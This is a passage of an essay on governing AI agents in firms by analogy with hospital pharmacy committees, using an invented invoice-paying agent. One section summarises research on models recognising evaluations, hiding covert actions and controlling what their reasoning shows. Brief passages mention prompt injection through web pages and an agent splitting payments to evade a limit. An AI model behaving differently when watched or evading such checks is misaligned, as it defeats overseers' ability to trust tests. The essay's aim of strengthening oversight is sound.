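*Paying for clinical AI* recommends that health systems count validation, monitoring and oversight as part of a tool's cost, along with the vendor's bill. Reviewing a cheap agent could easily cost more than the software itself.

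Suppose the invented firm receives 400 requests a year and a full review takes 100 hours. Reviewing every request in full would take 40,000 hours a year, the work of about 22 full-time staff at 1,800 hours each. If only one request in twenty got a full review, those 20 reviews would take 2,000 hours, or about one person's work. Adding 100 shorter reviews of five hours each, plus half an hour to sort each of the 400 requests, brings the total to 2,700 hours, the work of one and a half people.

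The same ratio would fail at the company with 18,000 agents, because fully reviewing one in twenty would mean 900 reviews and occupy 50 people for a year. A company of that size would have to group identical agents before sorting them.

### Which requests need a full review

Pharmacy committees already vary the depth of their reviews. Under the guidelines by Ciccarello and colleagues, a new chemical substance needs a full monograph. A drug very similar to a listed one can have a shorter one if the committee or its experts agree that the two drugs are therapeutically equivalent. New evidence about a listed drug goes into an addendum. In a class review, the committee compares all the drugs of one type and may remove some that duplicate others. The committee can also expedite a review when a drug treats a disease that has no other treatment, or when a serious safety concern emerges.

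Generic drugs that the FDA considers equivalent to the brand-name product need no committee vote. Staff should still check them for hazards such as a name that looks or sounds like another drug's. The guidelines advise a closer look at drugs with a narrow therapeutic range, for which a small difference in dose can make the treatment fail or poison the patient. Biosimilars, which are highly similar to an existing biological drug but not generically equivalent to it, go to the committee.

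When a second department copies an agent from the first, the copy is closer to a biosimilar than to a generic, because no regulator has certified that it is equivalent to the original and the second department has its own data and exceptions. A short review seems right for most copies. Agents that release payments resemble drugs with a narrow therapeutic range, where a small difference can cause serious harm, so the firm should review even a close copy in full.

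No standard criteria exist for sorting agents this way. The following would be a reasonable start, and the strictest answer in any row would decide the level of review.

| Question | Full review | Short review | Registration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm undo the action? | No, or only at high cost | Yes, with some work | The agent only produces drafts |
| Does it handle money? | It releases or commits money | It prepares transactions for a person to release | No |
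| Does it use personal data? | Sensitive data, such as health or pay | Ordinary business contacts | No |
| Does it contact outsiders? | Yes, without a person's approval | It drafts messages for a person to send | No |

The invoice agent needs a full review because it would release money, and the firm may not recover a payment to the wrong payee. If the sponsor no longer asked for the agent to release payments on its own, it could qualify for a short review. That gives sponsors a reason to describe their agents as mere drafting tools, so a reviewer should answer these questions by checking what the agent is actually permitted to do.

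Permissions can also be more dangerous together than apart. An agent that reads confidential files may be safe until someone lets it browse the web, where hidden instructions on a page could make it send those files out. So the reviewer has to look at the whole entry as well as each row. Each year the firm could also fully review a few randomly chosen agents from the last column to check whether the sorting misses anything serious.

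Some hospitals sort requests by subject. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a committee at UW Health, in Wisconsin, that does not oversee models with no clear connection to clinical care, such as a financial model that predicts the likelihood of payment. This rule makes sense for a clinical committee, but it would leave the invoice agent unreviewed unless another committee took it on.

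### AI inside software the firm already has

Sorting requests doesn't catch AI that arrives without a request. Jason Adams of UC Davis Health says that even the people asking for a product often don't know it contains AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling the rise of ‘shadow AI’*. Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, has added AI checkpoints to its IT department's intake process for new software.

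Those checkpoints catch new purchases, but vendors can also add AI to products a firm has used for years. In the Salesforce survey, the average organization managed 957 applications, according to CIO Dive. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports from the same survey that 36 percent of agents are prebuilt by software vendors, 34 percent are part of larger business platforms, and organizations build the other 30 percent themselves. If those figures are roughly right, a committee that hears only from employees building agents will miss most agents.

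Under UW Health's rules, the committee does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the health system can't modify the model and its performance is already well characterized. A firm could exempt a spam filter under the same two conditions. Few of the agents that vendors add to office software would meet the second condition, because no independent party has measured how they perform.

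For everything else, the firm's best tool is the contract, which can require vendors to announce new AI features and leave them off until the firm turns them on. A feature that summarizes what the user can already see might need only registration, but one that acts should go through the same sorting as a new agent, even if it costs nothing extra. Otherwise, an update to the accounting software could give the invented firm a second invoice agent that has no sponsor.

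### Duplicated and ownerless agents

Prakash and colleagues are concerned with what happens as such agents pile up. Departments build or buy agents that do the same work, and an agent may keep its permissions after its owner has moved to another job. Their framework, Unified Agent Lifecycle Management, has five layers:

1. A registry records each agent's owner, capabilities and permitted scope.
2. A coordination layer settles conflicts between agents.
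3. Limits on data and memory keep agents from seeing more patient information than they need.
4. Live controls check actions against policy and can shut an agent down.
5. A lifecycle layer gives every agent an expiry date and cancels its credentials when it retires.

No hospital has yet supplied data on how the framework performs, so the paper tests it by simulation. Prakash and colleagues modeled three fictional hospitals that started with 4, 10 and 22 agents, and ran each 1,000 times over six simulated months under four kinds of governance. In the hospital that started with 10 agents, 6.4 percent of agents ended up without an active owner or approval under the full framework, compared with 12.4 percent under a generic risk-management approach. That hospital had 0.12 incidents per agent per month under the full framework and 0.24 under the generic approach.

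These results are projections from assumed probabilities and provide little evidence about whether the framework would work in a real organization. In the model, the assumed detection rates are 78 to 92 percent of problems for the full framework when fully effective and 25 to 50 percent for the generic approach, so much of the framework's advantage follows from these assumptions. According to the paper, stalled adoption would erase about 80 percent of the benefit, although its own incident rates seem to imply a loss closer to half.

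A firm can still use the assumptions as questions to ask about itself. In the simulation, 5 percent of agents lose their owner each month. At that rate, if nobody assigned new owners, 46 percent of the agents present at the start of a year would have none by the end. A firm can measure its own rate by comparing the owners in its register with the personnel department's list of people who have left or changed jobs. It can catch many duplicates by searching the register for the same task before it accepts a new request.

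## The evidence required before admission

The invoice agent needs a full review, so somebody has to find out how often it makes errors. A drug's manufacturer has to do much of the equivalent work for the regulator before the request reaches the committee, but the invented firm will have to produce most of its own evidence.

### How a pharmacy committee weighs evidence

Ciccarello and colleagues want the strongest studies to drive formulary decisions. These are randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, and meta-analyses, which pool several studies. Observational studies rank lower because patients who did better on a drug may have been healthier to begin with. Reports of single cases and expert consensus rank lower still.

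Committees still read weaker kinds of evidence. A case report can reveal a harm too rare to show up in a trial, and when nobody has published data, the committee may have only expert opinion to rely on. Some hospitals grade each piece of evidence so members can see how much weight it deserves.

The committee reads all this in the drug monograph, which pharmacists help to prepare in a standard format. The writer should cite evidence for every statement or present it as a conclusion from evidence, and should label anything that is only opinion. The monograph should cover the drug's benefits and side effects, as well as practical hazards such as mistakes in preparing a dose or danger to the staff who handle it. It may also include a recommended decision, with any restrictions or training.

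Manufacturers offer committees their own dossiers. Ciccarello and colleagues advise using these only with "the utmost caution," because the dossiers' objectivity is open to challenge. Ciccarello and colleagues are especially wary of the economic studies, which often rest on simplifying assumptions that don't hold at a particular hospital. A hospital can replace some of those assumptions with its own records of outcomes and costs.

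Any cost analysis should also state whose costs it counts. A drug that lets patients go home sooner may save the hospital money while the patients pay for it at the pharmacy. For the invoice agent, the accounts department would compare the software fee with the clerks' hours, but the firm as a whole also has to count the review, the IT work and any money sent to the wrong payee that it can't recover.

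Ciccarello and colleagues consider it unreasonable to recommend a lower-quality drug just to save money. A firm can be less strict about invoices, and might accept a few more recoverable errors in return for a large saving, provided it has counted the errors.

This procedure depends on someone having run the trials. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show through adequate and well-controlled studies that a new drug works before they may sell it. A pharmacy committee therefore rarely has to ask a manufacturer for trials, though it can criticize the ones it receives.

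### The evidence that exists for AI agents

Even in medicine, AI tools have no equivalent of the drug trial system. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of experts, found little agreement on which tools need evaluation, how to evaluate them or who is responsible. Few AI tools have gone through a randomized trial. Published evaluations of any kind are rare for hospital business software such as scheduling and billing tools, and vendors rely on customer testimonials instead.

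Someone reviewing an agent for a firm will mostly find three kinds of evidence. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. They help in choosing a model, but their tasks don't involve the firm's own suppliers, and a developer may have trained its model on the published questions. A system card is a developer's report on a new model, describing tests of its abilities and safety. It is the closest equivalent to a manufacturer's dossier, but it covers the model without the tools and permissions that a particular agent will have. Vendors' case studies resemble medical case reports, but the vendor chooses which cases to include.

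Angus and colleagues expect developers of products the FDA does not regulate to test the claims they make for them. The maker of a billing tool, for example, will want to show that the tool raises revenue. By the same logic, the invoice agent's vendor will probably have good data on hours saved and poor data on payments to the wrong supplier.

In a 2025 letter to the White House's science office, AI leaders at UC San Diego Health and UCSF Health made a similar complaint, that health systems often waste a great deal of time testing models that turn out not to work well enough. Federal rules require vendors of certified electronic health records to disclose 31 facts about their predictive models, and the two systems' AI leaders found these disclosures helpful in screening. Other AI companies can choose what to disclose.

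A firm can ask for similar facts in its contract. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospitals to request validation data, known failure modes and any groups for whom a tool is less accurate. For the invoice agent, the equivalent of those groups might be handwritten bills or invoices in a foreign currency.

Outside audits of the big AI developers are only beginning. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. A buyer may learn from these audits whether a developer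 runs its business carefully, but probably not how often an agent built on its model pays the wrong supplier.

The FDA reviews some medical AI, but the law exempts a good deal of decision-support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains the four conditions that such software must meet to escape regulation as a device:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
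2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that he or she need not rely primarily on it.

An earlier version of the guidance, from January 6, had already relaxed the FDA's approach. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA would no longer enforce device rules against some tools that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

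An agent that started treatment without a professional would presumably fail the last two conditions. Rules for such systems are unsettled. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which has since drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents business, supports that approach.

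None of this applies to accounts departments. Angus and colleagues note that the law excludes administrative support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA would not review the invoice agent even if a hospital bought it. They add that FDA clearance doesn't necessarily require proof that patients do better.

The drug industry itself has trouble deciding what counts as proof for an agent. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, reviewed 113 sources and interviewed 18 experts about agents that help plan and run clinical trials. They found that existing standards cover risk, data quality and change control but don't specify how to show that an agent using several tools stayed within its limits. They propose checking both the steps an agent took and its final output, because a bad process can produce a plausible answer. For example, an agent ranking hospitals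 for a trial might read the requirements correctly but still produce a misleading ranking because it didn't pass on which hospitals have room.

Most of the researchers work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA or Nvidia, which have an interest in rules that companies can meet. The researchers also have not yet shown that different assessors would reach the same verdict. The advice is still useful for agents that handle invoices. An agent can match a bill to the wrong purchase order and still pay the right supplier by luck, and a reviewer who looks only at the payment will miss the error.

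### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of hospitals adopting an algorithm before there was enough evidence for it involves sepsis, a severe and sometimes fatal response to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of hospital record software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied the model to 38,455 past hospitalizations at their own medical center, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

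Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Only 12 percent of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis. The model flagged just 183 of the patients whom doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics.

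University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference between the two sets of figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognized, at about the time they recognized it. It also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected to Epic's definition of sepsis but did not think its analysis was wrong.

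Later studies found similar problems elsewhere. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Researchers at Northwell Health later pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, and found that the sepsis model averaged 0.65 (TechTarget, *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). Epic replied that most of these studies had examined its first-generation models.

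Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. The first independent validation at several health systems appeared more than three years later, in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

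| Version and setting | AUC | Share of alerts followed by sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own figures | 0.76 to 0.83 | Not given |
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Version 1, four systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7 to 14% |
| Version 2, Epic's own figures | 0.83 to 0.86 | Not given |
| Version 2, four systems, 2023–2025 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26% |

This time Epic's figures proved accurate. But the last column uses a threshold set to catch only 60 percent of sepsis cases, and even the better model's alerts were mostly false. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally.

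Some models do perform well outside the health system that developed them. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's own sepsis model in another system's emergency departments and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. But a buyer can't tell from a vendor's brochure whether a model is one of these.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of Epic's model, by the company's count. Publishing a model's failure evidently does not end its use. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner quoted by Angus and colleagues, doubts that any American health system can validate an AI algorithm in clinical care. Michigan's work suggests that he is too pessimistic about testing predictions against old records, though that is the easier part of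 validation.

### Five stages of evidence

There is no standard sequence of tests for admitting an agent to a firm. The five stages below would be a sensible one, because the firm learns something from each that it could not learn from the one before, and the agent can affect real payments only in the last two.

| Stage | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor tests | The firm reads the vendor's results | How the agent copes with this firm's suppliers |
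| Replay | The agent processes the firm's past invoices | Whether current invoices are different |
| Silent trial | The agent processes each day's invoices, and nobody acts on its outputs | How clerks will behave once they rely on it |
| Supervised pilot | The agent prepares payments and a clerk releases them | What the agent would do without the clerk |
| Randomized rollout | Chance decides which suppliers' invoices go to the agent | Errors too rare for the size of the trial |

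Replay is easy because the firm has 24,000 invoices from the past year and knows whom it paid, but it is also where the firm could most easily repeat Epic's mistakes. If a clerk corrected a supplier's bank details in March, and the agent reads the corrected record while processing a February invoice, the agent will look better than it is. The firm has to restore the records as they stood on the day each invoice arrived.

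The test can also mislead if the firm treats the clerk's answers as correct. It will then miss any error that the agent and the clerk both make, and it will mark the agent wrong when only the clerk made a mistake. Someone should check every disagreement, and a random sample of the agreements, against the suppliers' own statements of what the firm paid them.

A silent trial avoids the first problem because it tests the agent on events that haven't happened yet. It also tests the connections to live systems, including what the agent does when the supplier database is down. The trial requires computing time and extra labor for checking, since the clerks still do all their normal work. Two competing agents can run silently on the same invoices, as the two versions of Epic's model ran on the same patients.

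Angus and colleagues warn that accuracy on past data may not show how a tool will affect decisions in practice. People can come to favor automated suggestions and overlook evidence against them, a tendency called automation bias. A clerk who has approved 500 correct payments in a row may hardly look at the next one. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore treat human review as a control that must itself be tested. During a supervised pilot, the firm could plant a few dozen wrong payments and count how many the clerks catch, with a block in place so that any they miss are not paid.

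Only the randomized rollout can show whether the firm is better off with the agent. Angus and colleagues note that many industries outside health care, including insurance, already run quick randomized tests of their business software, while health systems rarely do. A firm may therefore find this stage easier than a hospital would. The firm should randomize by supplier instead of by invoice, because a supplier's badly formatted bills will probably cause the same error every month.

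Such a trial can measure hours saved within weeks, but measuring errors takes longer. Suppose clerks get 0.5 percent of payments wrong and the agent gets 0.25 percent wrong. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the firm would need about 9,400 invoices in each group. At 2,000 invoices a month in total, that would take more than nine months, and randomizing by supplier would take even longer. For most agents, a good silent trial and a supervised pilot will have to be enough.

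### How many cases are enough

A vendor or sponsor may point to a trial in which the agent made no errors. How much this shows depends on the number of cases, and reviewers can estimate it with a simple formula called the rule of three.

Suppose the agent's true error rate is *p*, and an error on one invoice doesn't make an error on another more likely. The probability of getting through *n* invoices without an error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

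(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *p* is approximately 3/*n*.

| Invoices with no error | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad payments a month, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 200 |
| 300 | About 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 2 |

An agent that processes 300 invoices without an error could still make 20 bad payments a month. The true rate may well be much lower, but the firm can't tell from 300 cases. Duke requires at least 30 evaluated runs before the limited launch of a record-search task. That is enough to catch frequent faults, but 30 perfect runs would still be consistent with an error rate of one in ten.

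Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 invoices processed without error, or six weeks of silent trial. If one error occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the same bound takes about 4,700 invoices. The committee should choose the bound before the trial starts, because otherwise the sponsor will be tempted to stop at whatever number looks good.

The right bound depends on what errors cost. If the average wrong payment were $2,000 and the firm recovered three-quarters of the money, an error rate of 1 percent would cost it $10,000 a month and a rate of 0.1 percent would cost $1,000. If the firm expects to save $8,000 a month in clerks' time, it can't approve the agent based on a test of 300 invoices, but 3,000 might be enough.

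All this assumes that the test invoices resemble future ones. They may do so on average and still include very few of the dangerous kind. If only 60 of the 3,000 invoices came from suppliers who had just changed their bank details, the upper bound for that group is 3/60, or 5 percent. The firm should identify such groups in advance and test extra cases from each. It should also count payments under $5,000 separately, since the agent would release these unaided. Testing on honest invoices also can't show how the agent would handle one that a criminal designed to fool it.

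### Models that recognize tests

The rule of three also depends on the agent behaving the same way after the test as during it. With a drug, this is hardly in doubt. Patients in a trial may take their tablets more reliably than other people, but the tablets can't respond to being in a trial. An AI model's output, however, depends on everything in its input, which can include signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously tidy set of files.

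In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 transcripts and prompts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. Both models and people found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

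A model that can spot a test when asked may not behave differently during one. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, studied whether models do in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen these remarks, covert actions became rarer, and when they removed the remarks, covert actions became more frequent. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

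By early 2026 this was interfering with outside testing. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no flagrant misbehavior in a preliminary look at the model. However, the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

Testers have mostly relied on a model's written reasoning to detect whether it recognizes that it is being tested. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year ago that the model didn't recognize one.

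For the invoice agent, the problem probably matters more for some failures than for others. A model that misreads a smudged account number is likely to do so both in tests and in real use. The research concerns behavior that a model might show only when nothing suggests a test, such as working around a spending limit or concealing a mistake. A clean record in the vendor's laboratory is much weaker evidence about such behavior than about misreadings.

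A silent trial on real work removes most of the clues that the agent is being tested. The suppliers exist, the files are as untidy as usual, and nobody has written a scenario to tempt the agent. Some clues remain in the software, though. If the payment tool returns a message that it recorded the payment but did not send it, the agent can tell that it is in a trial. The tool should return the same confirmation as in normal use, and the agent's instructions should not mention a trial.

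A silent trial is hard to keep up for longer tasks. An agent that writes to suppliers would get no replies, or would get replies to the clerk's letters instead of its own. The invoice agent is easier to test because it deals with most invoices in one pass, but next month's supplier statements will still reflect what the clerks paid.

A silent trial also can't test the agent on situations that don't arise. Six weeks of ordinary invoices may never include a payment just over the $5,000 limit that the agent could split in two. The firm can add such a case to the real invoices, where it will be harder to recognize as a test than it would be on its own. But a few clean results on such cases reveal very little about how often the agent would split payments. The firm should therefore have the payment system block split payments, whatever the trial shows.

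## Admitting with restrictions

Suppose the invented firm's agent has processed 300 test invoices without an error. By the rule of three, it could still get up to 1 percent of payments wrong. That error rate would be too high for the committee to grant the sponsor's full request, but it is a poor reason to reject the agent. The committee can instead admit it for restricted use, as a pharmacy committee can with a useful but risky drug.

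### The restrictions hospitals use

The simplest restriction is a set of criteria that a patient must meet before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. For example, a hospital might give intravenous acetaminophen only to patients who can't swallow the much cheaper tablets. Ciccarello and colleagues add that criteria can help when a drug is in short supply. They also want hospitals to have a process for patients who don't meet the criteria but need the drug anyway.

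A hospital can also restrict a drug to a specialty. It may let only oncologists order chemotherapy, because a mistake with these drugs can be fatal. For some powerful antibiotics, any doctor may write the order, but an infectious disease specialist must approve it before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. This rule, called preauthorization, also protects other patients, because overusing antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria that spread.

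Other drugs are safe only in certain wards. Hospitals restrict neuromuscular blockers to operating rooms and critical care because patients who receive them can't breathe without a ventilator.

Requiring the medical director's approval suits an expensive drug that the committee has found to have little or no role at the hospital. A typical case would be a new cancer drug that costs far more than the listed one and works no better. A doctor who still wants it for a patient has to persuade the director.

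The FDA itself restricts some dangerous drugs by requiring a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety program with conditions for prescribers, pharmacies or patients. Thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, has one of the strictest. Only certified prescribers and pharmacies may supply it, and patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. Ciccarello and colleagues advise a committee to check that the hospital can meet a program's requirements before listing the drug. The invented firm's bank or insurer might set similar conditions, such as refusing to cover losses on payments that no person authorized.

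### Whether restriction works

The best evidence comes from antibiotics. Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* (2017), a review by an international organization that assesses medical evidence, covered 221 studies, 58 of them randomized. It divided the hospitals' methods into restriction, which uses rules to reduce the opportunity to prescribe in a certain way, and enablement, which includes advice and feedback. The randomized trials gave these results:

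| Outcome | Usual care | With the intervention | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated according to the hospital's antibiotic policy | 43% | 58% | 29 |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 11 days | About 9 days | 14 |
| Deaths | 11% | 11% | 28 |
| Length of hospital stay | – | 1.1 days shorter | 15 |

The trials behind the first row mostly tested enablement, so the rise from 43 to 58 percent shows little about what restriction does alone. To separate the two, the reviewers compared effects across 29 randomized trials and 91 studies that tracked prescribing before and after a change. Restriction and enablement were each associated with better compliance, and restriction worked better when the hospital also gave advice. The reviewers had high confidence in both findings, but fewer than half of the before-and-after studies of restriction included any enablement.

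A hospital with one pharmacist to spare has to decide whether that person should approve prescriptions in advance or review them a few days later. Three American studies compared the two methods and reached different conclusions.

*What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention* (Tamma et al., 2017) compared preauthorization with later review at Johns Hopkins by assigning two medical teams to each method and swapping them after four months. Patients received a median of 6 days of antibiotic therapy per 1,000 patient-days under later review, compared with 8 under preauthorization. Doctors' first choices broke the hospital's guidelines more often under later review, but by the third day their prescriptions followed the guidelines more often. According to Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016), the researchers favored combining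 the two methods, or using later review where a hospital could afford only one.

Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, planned to test strict preauthorization at four hospitals in North Carolina, but the hospitals refused. Their leaders believed doctors did not want limits on prescribing, and they would not adopt the rule without constant access to trained specialists. The researchers instead tested a weaker version that let patients have the first dose before a pharmacist reviewed the order. Each hospital used this version for six months and review after about three days for another six. Antibiotic use fell from 965 to 925 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days under the later review, compared with the same months a year earlier, but did not fall under the weakened preauthorization.

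The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania had the opposite experience. Until June 2009, its doctors needed approval for several broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria. The hospital then dropped the rule for three of them and had its stewardship team review every patient on those drugs each weekday. Jenkins (2015), in a commentary on a study of the change, reports that use of broad-spectrum drugs against one large group of bacteria had been falling each month by 4 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. After the change, it rose by 0.8 a month. Use of antifungal drugs also began to rise, although doctors still needed approval for those, so something else at the hospital may have changed.

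None of the three studies was a randomized trial, and the hospitals differed in staff and habits. The two methods also catch different mistakes. Preauthorization can stop a bad first choice, while a later reviewer has more information. In the North Carolina hospitals, laboratory cultures were available for 28 percent of early reviews and 53 percent of later ones. Pharmacists judged 20 percent of prescriptions inappropriate in the early reviews and 41 percent in the later ones.

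Many hospitals now combine preauthorization with later review. Manice, Plattner and colleagues surveyed 62 American pediatric programs in 2023 for *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* (2025). Only 5 percent relied mainly on preauthorization, while 53 percent relied on later review and 42 percent on a mixture. Of the programs that used preauthorization at all, 61 percent let doctors start a restricted drug overnight and required approval to continue it.

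Advice can also work without an expert on duty. Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, report a randomized trial in 59 hospitals, some of which added prompts to their ordering software. The prompts cut the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics by 28 percent compared with routine stewardship, with no difference in safety.

The effect of in-person advice may not last after the visits stop. In *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention* (2025), specialists at a large university hospital went to the bedside to discuss prescriptions for carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11 percent in the first month. It later rose by 14.9 percent, apparently once the visits stopped.

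### Harm that moves elsewhere

A restriction can achieve its goal and still cause harm. In 1996, a hospital in Queens, New York, cut its use of cephalosporins, a large family of antibiotics, by 80 percent to control a resistant strain of *Klebsiella* bacteria. Rahal and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 1998 that cases of that strain fell by 44 percent. But doctors had turned to another antibiotic, imipenem, and cases of imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* bacteria rose by 69 percent.

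*Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* warns of delays in starting treatment and of the same shift to other drugs when hospitals use preauthorization without feedback. Some clinicians switch drugs deliberately. In a survey by Anderson and colleagues, 31 percent admitted choosing a different antibiotic at least once to avoid the pharmacist.

The Cochrane reviewers found seven studies that raised concerns about delayed treatment or a loss of trust between infection specialists and other doctors. They had low confidence in this evidence and asked for more research on the unintended effects of restriction. They did not ask for more research on whether such programs reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, because they considered that settled.

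Restrictions also take a lot of time to approve and carry out. In the North Carolina study, getting the two methods approved by each hospital's committees took a median of 95 days. The pharmacists then spent 5 to 19 hours a week on reviews, depending on the hospital, and still reached only 31 percent of eligible patients.

A firm that restricts its invoice agent should count wrong payments and hours worked across the whole accounts department. If the agent makes fewer errors because it passes every difficult invoice to an overworked clerk, the firm may be no better off.

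### Restrictions for an agent

A hospital's restrictions mostly govern doctors, who may ignore them or find a way around them. But a firm can build many of its restrictions into software that, for example, blocks an agent from editing supplier records. The antibiotic studies are most relevant to the rules that still depend on people, such as a requirement for a clerk's approval.

For the invoice agent, the committee could combine the following restrictions.

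| What the firm limits | Rule for the invoice agent | Closest restriction on a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Task | It handles only invoices that match a purchase order, from suppliers whose bank details have not changed in 90 days | Criteria for use |
| User | Only trained accounts staff may run it | Restriction to a specialty |
| Data | It can read invoices, purchase orders and supplier records, but not email or payroll | None |
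| Action | It can prepare payments but not edit supplier records | Listing a drug's tablets but not its injection |
| Setting | The bank sends each payment two days after release, and a clerk can cancel it until then | Restriction to certain wards |
| Spending | It releases only payments under $500, up to a monthly total | A maximum dose |
| Human approval | A clerk releases everything else | Preauthorization |
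| Expiry date | Its permission to release payments ends after six months | A limit on the length of treatment |

The two-day delay makes later review possible for payments. Later review works for antibiotics partly because a doctor can stop a course after three days with little harm, but a firm may never recover money it has sent to the wrong account. The delay also gives the reviewer new information, because a delivery may arrive or a supplier may query a remittance notice in the meantime. The firm would have to release payments two days earlier to avoid paying late.

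An expiry date is stronger than the review date in the sponsor's original entry because the agent's permission lapses unless someone makes the case for renewing it. If a busy committee misses a review date, the agent carries on as before. *Sustainability and Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program on Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Consumption* (2026) describes a parallel at a South Korean hospital, where the pharmacy committee decided that any antibiotic course longer than 14 days should trigger a review.

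When the permission expires, the invoice agent should go back to preparing payments for a clerk to release. If it stopped working entirely, the accounts department would face a month of unpaid bills, and the committee would feel obliged to renew the permission without looking at the evidence.

### Public schemes that admit software with conditions

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large federal hospital system, has long kept something like a formulary for software. Its Technical Reference Model lists the technologies that staff may use. A common status is "approved with constraints," and a constraint may forbid use with sensitive data unless the software encrypts it. The list gives decisions by version and calendar quarter, so staff can see in advance when an approval will end. But it was designed for ordinary software, and staff can learn little from an approved version number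 about what an agent may do.

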